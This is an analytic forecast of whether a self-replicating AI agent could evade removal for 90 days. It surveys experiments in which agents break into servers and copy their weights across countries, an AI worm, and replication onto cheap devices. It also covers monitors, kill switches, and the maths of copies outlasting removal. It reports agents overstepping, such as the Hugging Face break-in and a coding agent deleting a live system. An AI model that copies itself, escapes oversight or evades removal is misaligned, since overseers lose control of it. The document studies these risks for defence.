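|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, for three months or more | 97% | 30% | 98% |
| Only the companies that make closed models | 70% | 30% | 79% |

The last column treats the two routes as independent. Once a capable model is public, agents acting on their own hardly change the total, so whether AI systems "want" to escape has little effect on whether an uncontrolled agent gets started. It could affect what happens next, because an agent that escaped from a leading company's computers with its own weights would probably be more capable than anything a hobbyist could download.

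The date the ability becomes public matters more. If a closed model first becomes capable enough in March 2027, hobbyists would have something similar by the summer, given the usual lag of a few months. If the closed model reaches that point in August instead, they probably won't have it before 2 October, and the lower row of the table applies.

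## Can an AI agent copy itself and keep going

Those percentages are based on the assumption that some model can find computers, copy itself onto them and cope when things go wrong. Researchers have tested copying the most. In two years, agents have gone from duplicating themselves on a machine they already controlled to breaking into other machines and continuing from there. Researchers know much less about whether an agent could then keep itself running for months.

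### The early tests

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. The agents dealt with missing files and software conflicts on their own, sometimes by restarting the machine. But they already had full access to the machine, so the task was roughly what a junior system administrator does. Air and colleagues report that the same group later got a 70% success rate from a model less than half the size.

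The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published RepliBench, a test suite by Black, Stickland and colleagues, in 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test whether a model can get resources, take a model's weights out of its developer's systems, copy itself onto new computers and stay on them for long periods. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. UK AISI found that models were good at getting computers, for example by using a cloud provider's controls, but struggled to copy themselves onto those computers and keep their access. The institute tested each ability separately and did not claim that a model with all of them could combine them.

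The models of 2026 have largely overcome the difficulty with copying. None of the later tests lasted more than a week, so they don't show whether the models can keep access for longer.

### Copying by breaking in

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade, published what they believe is the first test to combine a break-in with a full copy. An agent had to get into a server, install a model and harness there, and get the new copy to answer a query. Three generations of Claude attempted it:

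| Model and release date | Runs | Took full control of the server | Moved the weights | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Even the oldest of these models took control of the server every time, so nearly all of the improvement over nine months came in the later steps of moving 119 gigabytes of weights and getting an unfamiliar machine to run them. OpenAI's models also improved, from 0% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused.

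None of the Claude or GPT agents copied itself, though. They couldn't reach their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% is therefore Opus 4.6's success rate at installing another developer's model. The agents that did copy themselves ran on Qwen models. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B in 33%, although it has only 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

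Air and colleagues then gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

We can't infer a success rate from that one successful chain. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, an agent that tried each hop only once would complete all three about once in 1,000 times. But an agent can retry, and at 6% it would need about 17 attempts for each new copy. A replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a new copy would appear every 8 to 17 hours. Even with that success rate, an agent could multiply if it kept finding suitable machines and nobody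 removed it.

The researchers told the agent where each target was and made sure the target had the necessary GPUs. Each target also had one simple flaw, no monitoring, and login details stored where an intruder could get them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and this vulnerable.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

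*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an AI-driven worm that doesn't need a GPU on every machine it infects. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed its open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines, including internet-connected devices, sent their queries to one of the machines running the model.

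In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. This matters because defenders usually stop a worm by patching a fixed list of flaws.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives the success rate for each step. The worm detected about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in, for an overall success rate of about 37%. The researchers had given the worm ready-made tools for copying, the stage at which Palisade's Qwen agents failed most often, so the 88% is not directly comparable with Palisade's much lower results.

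The researchers had also planted common weaknesses throughout the network. But they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal's version might do better against defenders than theirs. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call."

The worm's model fits on a single GPU, and researchers had dismissed models of that size in earlier studies as too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues argue that small models can reason well enough but lack the necessary knowledge, which a good harness can supply at the right moment. If they are right, forecasters can't judge what a small model could do from its performance in an ordinary harness. The team has kept its harness private and plans to share it only with vetted researchers. That will slow other people down, though a well-funded criminal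 group could presumably build something similar.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could spread without data centres by using poorly secured devices in people's homes. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) names the researchers as William Zhou and Daniel Freeman. They ran several separate experiments, and no single model did everything the headlines described.

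Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that researchers simulated eight Android devices on Google's cloud and left an unprotected connection open on each. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, had to spread from device to device and get a model working on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

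GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server because its weights take up more than a terabyte and would not have fitted on the devices. No other open-weight model in the study could finish the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. The weaker models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't use that help well. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would therefore almost certainly have stopped the spread, even with eight working copies of Llama in place.

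A different experiment tested only the set-up step. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, which ranged from a tiny hobbyist computer to data-centre chips. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Qwen's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. This is some of the best evidence so far that a line of copies could adapt, getting better at spreading by inheriting a text file rather than by being retrained.

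The researchers also bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran one model, Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma4-26B-A4B, across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, an agent that needed 1,000 tokens for each step of its work would take 43 minutes per step.

Anthropic's researchers estimate from the speeds they measured that an agent would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device with Qwen3.5-9B, and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Two million devices, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet at its peak, could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together they would have the computing power of about 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. That many would cost $100–160 an hour at the rental prices in Palisade's study, so an agent with even a modest income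 would do better to rent.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agents' working time, even at the fastest speed, but the copies would be working in parallel. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take 50 to 106 days if every copy of Gemma produced another in 71 to 150 hours. This assumes that nothing fails and nobody intervenes, and the growth would take far longer if each of the 15 boxes in a group needed its own set-up. Slow copying makes an outbreak easier to stop but doesn't rule one out before 2028.

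### Models that can replicate and models small enough to spread

To spread without outside help, a model must be capable enough to copy itself and small enough to run on the machines it captures. The 2026 tests differ a lot on this.

| Test | Model doing the work | Model it installed | Where the copies ran | Could the copies carry on alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Servers with GPUs | Sometimes |
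| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | Servers with one GPU | Yes, for three hops |
| Guan and colleagues | An undisclosed model | Itself | Machines with one GPU, plus weaker ones that relied on them | Yes, for seven days |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated Android devices | Almost certainly not |

The gap is still wide on household gadgets. The TV boxes had at most 4 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take at least 250 of them just to hold GLM-5.2. The gap has already closed on a machine with one good GPU, at least when the target is easy to break into. Anthropic's small models probably did worse than Qwen3.6-27B because TV boxes and similar devices are much less familiar than a GPU server, which has standard software.

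Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters or fewer could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. It bases this on how quickly such models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expects small models that spread their own weights to follow soon after.

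The projected date is plausible, but a model's general ability only roughly predicts whether it can replicate. The projection also treats as necessary the level of ability that was enough in a simplified network without some of the usual security measures. Even if the projection is exactly right, a 26-billion-parameter model will still need 15 TV boxes and run very slowly on them. Trouble seems more likely to start on ordinary computers with powerful graphics cards. Air and colleagues point out that the smaller Qwen models can run on consumer cards, and there are far more gaming PCs than GPU servers.

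Agents that copy only their harness, instructions and memory avoid the size problem. *Personality self-replicators* argues that they could be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The comparison with viruses is doubtful as long as the agents depend on a model provider that can cut them off.

### Real defences and real money

Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade and co-wrote its study, thinks such results mean that people are getting close to being unable to shut down a rogue AI. Once an agent is copying itself between machines in different countries, no single switch can turn it off. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, is less alarmed because the test systems were much easier to attack than a properly monitored company network. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports both views. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication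 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would look suspicious.

O'Reilly is right about the tests, and the objection about file size is strong for an office network. It is weaker for servers with suitable GPUs, which matter most because a full copy can run only there. Their owners download huge model files all the time, so an intruder's transfer would look fairly normal, although the owner might soon wonder why the GPUs were busy. Ladish's conclusion goes beyond what Palisade measured, because nobody in the experiment tried to remove the copies.

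Other evidence suggests that real defences would slow agents down more than stop them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users and a professional security team, for about $1,000 each. In July, OpenAI's agents got into the real systems of Hugging Face. The agents didn't also install themselves and stay in either case, but breaking in no longer looks like the step most likely to fail.

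A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of the replication tests made an agent pay its own costs. The researchers supplied the machines, or the agent took them over for free. The little evidence from elsewhere suggests that agents struggle to earn money. The one on iLands earned nothing in 12 days, and Mythos 5 failed to raise even enough for a phone number. An agent on hijacked computers can do without an income, but it has to keep replacing the machines whose owners notice it. An agent that someone launches with a few thousand dollars could avoid both problems for 90 days if it stayed small.

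### Running for months

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the usual evidence is METR's time horizon. The longest horizon METR had measured by May was 3.1 hours at 80% reliability. If it has kept doubling every four months, it is now about 10 hours, and at that rate it will be about 57 hours by 2 October 2027.

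METR has since made its tests harder by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

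Agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The figures for March were 23% and 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

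Naam has a good case about the level of ability, but OpenAI's figures still show fast progress. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can manage at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Results also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Much of what an agent would do to keep itself running is closer to monitoring.

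A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can finish, not how long it can keep running. To last 90 days, an agent has to get through a series of problems smaller than a 90-day project, such as a full disk or a closed account, without making a mistake it can't recover from. Suppose one potentially fatal problem comes up each week, or about 13 in 90 days. If the agent solves each with probability p, its chance of lasting is p^13.

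| Chance of solving each problem | One copy lasts 90 days | At least one of ten independent copies lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 43% |
| 90% | 25% | 95% |
| 95% | 51% | Over 99% |

The last column is too optimistic, because copies of the same agent would tend to make the same mistakes, and one security update might remove them all. But it shows why copying and endurance can't be judged separately, since an unreliable agent may last a long time if it can replace copies faster than it loses them.

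Direct evidence that agents can keep running covers only periods of days. The Toronto worm ran for a week without human help, and OpenAI's agents were active for 12 days in July on computers that OpenAI was paying for. The February judgement now looks too cautious for runs of a week or two. Nobody has published a test that would confirm or refute it for runs of 90 days.

### When open-weight models could catch up

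The best closed models are probably well ahead of the open-weight models in the replication tests, which anyone can download. How soon hobbyists and criminals get similar ability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months for hacking and related tasks.

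Palisade's results fit that estimate. By early May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B was succeeding more often than Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but much less often than Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models will match in spring 2027 the closed models of October 2026.

| Lag | Date when open-weight models catch up | Days left until 2 October 2027 | Days left until 31 December 2027 |
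|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16 April 2027 | 169 | 259 |
| Seven months | 16 May 2027 | 139 | 229 |

The column for 2 October matters most because a removal effort has to begin by then. Open-weight models that can hack as well as October's closed models would be available for about half of the remaining 300 days. That is enough time for someone to release an agent and for its victims to start trying to remove it.

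It is less certain whether this would help the agent much. A model that matches October's best will probably be about as large as GLM-5.2, and a copy of it would need a whole cluster of GPUs. Small models would reach that level later. The lag could also shrink or grow. It would grow, for example, if developers of open-weight models started to hold back their strongest ones.

The previous section assumed a shorter lag of a few months, which is typical of general benchmarks. With a lag of six to seven months, a closed model that first became capable enough in March 2027 would have an open-weight equivalent in September or October rather than the summer. That would be too late for the three months of public availability that make a release almost certain. To be public for three months by 2 October, a model must be out by 2 July, so its closed equivalent would have to exist by about the end of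 2026.

### How likely a capable model is in time

For the forecast, a capable model is one that could find computers, copy itself and deal with ordinary setbacks for 90 days if nobody made a serious effort to remove it. Closed models at the end of 2026 can very probably copy themselves. It is much less clear whether they could find or pay for enough computers and avoid a fatal mistake for 90 days. A 40% chance that the best of them meet the whole definition seems reasonable. The chance that an open-weight equivalent is public by 2 July should be a little lower, say 35%, because open-weight models might lag closed ones by more than seven months.

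Closed models will have ten months to improve before 2 October. At Kokotajlo's and Lifland's rates, time horizons will grow about fivefold in that time, and developers are working hard to make models better at the long, unsupervised work that an agent would need to do to keep itself going. This justifies a probability of about 60% that at least one capable model of any kind will exist by 2 October.

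| Who has a capable model in time | Probability |
|---|---|
| Anyone, for three months or more | 35% |
| Only the companies that make closed models, or the public for less than three months | 25% |
| Nobody | 40% |

These estimates are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably move any of them by 15 points. The result of a test in which an agent had to find its own machines, pay for them and keep running for a month would justify changing them much more than another record for copying speed would.

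## Can people find such an agent and stop it

The previous section estimated the chance that a model could keep an agent going for 90 days if nobody seriously tried to remove it. The forecast also depends on the chance that the agent would last if somebody did try. Removal has four stages, and a failure at any of them can leave a copy running.

| Stage | Who acts | What slows them |
|---|---|---|
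| Noticing the agent | Victims, model and cloud providers, banks | The agent's activity resembles ordinary automated traffic |
| Finding its machines | Security firms, providers, police | Each company sees only its own records |
| Cutting them off | Owners, providers, courts | Borders, unclear authority, services that would go down too |
| Preventing a return | Owners, software makers, police | Cost, and owners who don't care |

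### Noticing the agent

AI developers have become quick to notice misbehaving agents on their own computers. OpenAI now uses several layers of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face break-in through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system, but 30 hours would have been plenty of time to act.

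Nobody has such a clear view of agents elsewhere. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that an uncontrolled agent might leave, and grade each by how easily outsiders could observe it and how informative it would be. Unexpected copying between machines would be strong evidence, but is hard to observe without a regulator's access to company records. Activity at all hours is easier to observe but is weak evidence, because ordinary software also runs all night. The specialists they interviewed had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to model providers, the inference chokepoint. They found an agent's output the most reliable behavioural sign. For example, an agent might do far more than its task requires, or apply the skill of a state hacking team to something trivial.

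Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Cloud and model providers have the most useful records, but most of them are not looking for uncontrolled agents. An agent that runs its own weights on a private machine is even harder to detect because it sends nothing to a model provider. It can go undetected for a long time if it does very little. To earn money or spread, it must interact with other people's systems, and each interaction is a chance for someone to notice it.

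The first sign will probably be mundane, such as a surprising bill or a slow server. Some agents are impossible to miss. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. An agent that steals a little GPU time from a university might go unnoticed for months, but in that case the forecasting question would not resolve to Yes.

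### Finding every machine

A company that finds one copy usually knows nothing about the others. Investigators can compare records between companies and search public ones, such as the history of which internet addresses a web domain has pointed to. A captured copy may help them more, because an agent keeps its memory as text, which may well list the accounts and machines that other copies use. The agent could encrypt these notes, but the copy has to be able to read them, so the key will often be on the same machine.

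Investigators also have to establish who or what is responsible for an incident. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. Establishing responsibility emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response. An ownerless agent, a criminal's botnet and a foreign state's weapon may look the same for weeks, but a government will treat them very differently.

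Even a thorough search can't prove that no copy is left. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, even on a developer's own computers, because ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many more in the process. In July, OpenAI's staff missed one running version of a model on the company's own computers and found it six days later. Searching thousands of strangers' machines would be much harder. But a file of weights is harmless until something runs it, so defenders only need to find active copies and whatever might restart them.

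### Cutting the copies off and keeping them off

Defenders have to choose between speed and completeness. If they delete each copy as they find it, the remaining copies may notice and move. If they wait until they have found them all, as police often do with botnets, the agent has more time to spread. Waiting makes sense against malware that has been stable for years, but much less against an agent whose numbers double every week.

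It may also be unclear who is allowed to stop an agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when an agent is part of business software, that authority might belong to either the vendor or the customer's head of IT, and that stopping the agent could interrupt critical services. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is close to impossible. He advises organisations to control their own agents and keep everyone else's out. This is sound advice for a company with a security team, but it doesn't address agents on machines that nobody looks after.

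Borders mainly delay efforts to stop an agent. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes on its own evidence, but a police request to another country may take weeks. Some GPU owners accept cryptocurrency and ask renters few questions. No country seems likely to become a permanent refuge, though an agent that copies itself every day doesn't need one. Countries under heavy sanctions have few good GPUs and want them for other things, and most other governments would give in to pressure from countries with many victims.

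To stop an agent coming back, people have to change stolen passwords, fix the flaws it used and delete its saved memory. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that expire, so they "don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry works even if nobody has noticed a problem, but only for agents that somebody set up carefully. On hijacked machines, the owners have to do the cleanup, and the history of the Conficker worm suggests that many won't.

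### When copies outlast removal

Whether an agent survives depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast it loses copies. If each copy makes *b* new ones a day and lasts an average of *L* days before it fails or somebody removes it, it makes an average of *b* × *L* copies during its life. The population tends to grow if that number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that set-up on cheap devices would take up to about 50 hours with one small model and 150 hours with another. At 50 hours, each copy makes 24/50 = 0.48 new ones a day, so copies must last more than about 2.1 days for the population to grow. At 150 hours, each copy makes 0.16 new ones a day and must last more than about 6.3 days. Copying is faster on vulnerable GPU servers. Tests by Air and colleagues imply one new copy every 8 to 17 hours, so copies there would only have to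 last that long.

A population that tends to grow can still die out early through bad luck. Call the chance of this *q* for a single starting copy. The first thing that happens to that copy is either its removal, with probability 1/(1 + *bL*), or the creation of a second copy, with probability *bL*/(1 + *bL*). After a removal the agent is gone. After a copy there are two lineages, and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². Therefore

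q = 1/(1 + bL) + (bL/(1 + bL)) × q²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = 1/(*bL*). The second applies when *bL* is above 1. Otherwise extinction is certain.

| Average life of a copy | Dies out, 50-hour set-up | Dies out, 150-hour set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Certain | Certain |
| 5 days | 42% | Certain |
| 10 days | 21% | 63% |
| 30 days | 7% | 21% |

An agent is much more likely to survive if it starts with more copies. If each new copy takes 150 hours to set up and copies last ten days on average, a population that starts with one copy has a 63% chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has less than a 1% chance.

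The model assumes that copying and removal happen at random and at constant rates, that every copy is equally able to reproduce, that copies succeed or fail independently, and that there are always more machines to take. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the last is false over 90 days. With a 50-hour set-up and a ten-day life, the population would double every 1.8 days and outnumber all the world's computers well before day 90. Copies also don't fail independently, which helps defenders, because one security update or one decision by a model provider can remove many copies at once. Defenders also learn, so *L* will probably fall over time.

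A few neglected machines can let an agent spread even when most owners remove it quickly. Suppose owners clean nine machines in ten after a day, but the copy on the tenth goes unnoticed for 90 days. Copies then last 9.9 days on average, which is long enough for growth even with a 150-hour set-up. A single starting copy would be more likely to die out than the formula implies, because it would probably land on a well-kept machine. An agent that got past that stage would run mainly on neglected ones.

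A shrinking population can also last long enough to produce a Yes. If set-up takes 150 hours and a copy lasts five days on average, each copy makes only 0.8 others. In the same model, one copy has about a 0.6% chance of having any descendants left after 90 days. If the agent already has 100 copies when the removal effort starts, the chance that any remain is 43%, and with 1,000 copies it is over 99%. For this forecast, how far an agent has spread before anyone reacts may matter more than whether it can keep growing afterwards.

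### Ends that need no defender

An agent on rented machines stops when it can't pay. These are the costs of 30 days of nonstop use at the 2026 prices Air and colleagues gave, with the largest model costed at the middle row's price per GPU:

| Model | Hardware | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Small, about 27 billion parameters | 1 GPU | $720–1,440 |
| Medium, about 122 billion parameters | 2 GPUs | $3,600–5,760 |
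| Largest open-weight models, about 1 terabyte | At least 13 GPUs | $23,400–37,440 |

There is very little evidence that agents can earn such sums, and the iLands agent and Mythos 5 both failed to raise much smaller amounts. Crime might pay better, but it may not bring in enough either. CrowdStrike's minimum estimate of what Sality's operator stole with the botnet's main tool works out to about $1,600 a month over eight years, which is barely enough to rent one GPU for a small model. An agent that can find serious software flaws might sell them for much more, if it could find a buyer who paid.

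An agent with savings can run for a while without income. With $5,000, a single small copy could run for 104 to 208 days, which is long enough. Two copies would spend the same money in half the time, so an agent that copies itself onto rented machines is harder to remove but runs out of money sooner. Stolen access to a commercial model costs the agent nothing, but the account's owner will probably see the charges within a month.

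An agent's software can also break when a disk fills up, an update changes a program the harness relies on, or a provider retires the model. Using an open-weight model avoids the last problem, and a capable agent should manage most of the others, though a mistake in its own instructions could pass to every later copy. Patching can keep an agent off new machines, and it can end the copies on machines the agent already runs on if the owner restarts or reinstalls them. The Toronto worm exploited flaws that became public after its model's training, so patches might slow such an agent without stopping it.

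### What companies can switch off

OpenAI has built the fastest known shutdown system, called Control Room, for its own research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, OpenAI marks its number as terminated, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

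Importantly, the switch doesn't need the agent's cooperation, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* makes clear. An agent can't take another step without a model's output, although a program it has already started on somebody else's computer would keep running. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so a fast switch alone would not have prevented the hesitation that helped prolong the September incident.

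Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate tools for taking down the models it serves to the public. It has also cut frontier training off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that constantly try to escape, so that staff can find gaps first. These measures make it less likely that an agent will escape from OpenAI with its own weights, but they have no effect on an agent that a hobbyist builds from a downloaded model.

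Model and cloud providers can also check their customers' identities. Strict checks would make it harder for an agent to open a new account each time it lost one, which is how an agent without its own weights would try to keep running. But pseudonymous access is still available, and a checked customer can lend, lose or resell an account. Nearly every provider would need to run checks for them to work well, because the agent needs only one careless provider. At the hardware level, Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September, a product meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their bounds. It can help only where the owner of the chips wants that protection.

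### The bills in Congress

Neither of the two American kill-switch bills would do much to change this before the deadline. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

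*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would cover any system that takes more than $100 million in computing to train and, if a company offers it to others, earned that company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill probably would not have covered that incident. The break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured tests and systems that nobody outside the company can use.

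The Senate's version is Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected on 16 September to Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill. Paul feared that the requirement was so broad that it would cover ordinary products, such as software that analyses prescriptions. The Senate can still consider the bill through its normal process.

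Congress may still pass a bill. Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both said in October that they hoped for action before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced, though Democrats, Lieu's party, will control both chambers of the new Congress. The Homeland Security Department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules, so a law passed in spring 2027 could take effect before October. Its main benefit would be to settle who may order a shutdown, since the companies it covers can already switch off their own models and the government has already used export law to force a restriction on two of Anthropic's.

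A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with the earlier stages of removing an agent. Two House members announced the bill on 9 September, and it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for discovering agents, tracking them and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Better records of legitimate agents would make stray ones easier to pick out. But guidelines take time to write and longer to adopt, and careless owners may not read them.

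### Extreme measures

If an agent threatened millions of lives, governments could consider measures that would be absurd against a botnet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examines three that a country could in principle carry out alone and quickly:

- a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area;
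- a shutdown of the global internet;
- a specialised AI that hunts the rogue one.

The internet has so many cables and alternative routes that shutting it down might be practically impossible, according to a summary of the paper by the news site 112.ua. Barnett adds that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses, so even a pulse from a nuclear detonation might not destroy every copy of the agent. Both measures would also severely harm hospitals, power grids and the organisations trying to coordinate the response.

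A pulse or an internet shutdown hardly matters for this forecast. The strict reading requires governments to use every measure short of cutting off services that the general public depends on, and either of these would go far beyond that. The hunting AI matters more, because a modest version, which searches for copies of a known agent and reports them to the owners of the machines, could be cheap and legal. It would identify more machines for owners to clean, but it couldn't make them do it. A version that broke into machines to delete copies would face legal problems and might do damage of its own.

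| Means | Model on a company's servers | Scattered open-weight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model's output | Seconds to hours after a decision | Not available |
| Identity checks | Hard to replace lost accounts | Affect rented machines only |
| Kill-switch laws | Clearer authority to order a stop | No company to order |
| Closing cloud accounts | Ends the harness there | One provider at a time |
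| Cleaning machines | Rarely needed | Essential, and slow |
| Extreme measures | Unnecessary | Uncertain, with terrible side effects |

### Whether effort keeps up with harm

The most reassuring argument about shutdown is that people try harder to stop an agent when it does more harm. If so, the agents that last will mostly be harmless.

This is broadly right for the agents of 2026, and some evidence supports it. Conficker survived for years partly because it had stopped doing anything that worried people. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accepted serious interruptions to its research. But the argument assumes that harm comes early enough to trigger the effort. An agent could spread quietly for two months before doing anything alarming, and by then even good defenders may not reach every copy. The skills that make an agent harmful also overlap with those that help it hide. And more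 effort helps only if defenders have some means of stopping the agent. A government can spend a hundred times as much on the search and still have no off switch for open-weight copies.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues the opposite, that governments' power to restrain AI is shrinking. AI chips are spreading to more countries and owners. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year, so dangerous models will come within reach of smaller groups. Released weights can't be recalled. As people come to depend on AI, switching it off becomes more painful. There may be no clear sign when the last chance to act has passed.

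Barnett asks whether governments could halt the development of AI, which is a much bigger task than removing one agent. Most of these trends also take years to have their effect. Over the 300 days before a removal effort must begin, the same rates would cut the computing needed for training by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 29, but this applies more to making a model than to running copies of it. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, and an agent that needs a cluster of GPUs will have trouble running anywhere else. Governments will therefore probably keep strong control through 2027 over agents that need a lot of hardware, though their control over small models is already weak.

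The two arguments are more compatible than they first seem. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. Such a system would be hard to eradicate and not worth a huge effort, which is consistent with the reassuring argument. The two arguments would conflict over a small model that could do serious damage. Whether one exists by October 2027 depends mainly on how fast small open-weight models improve.

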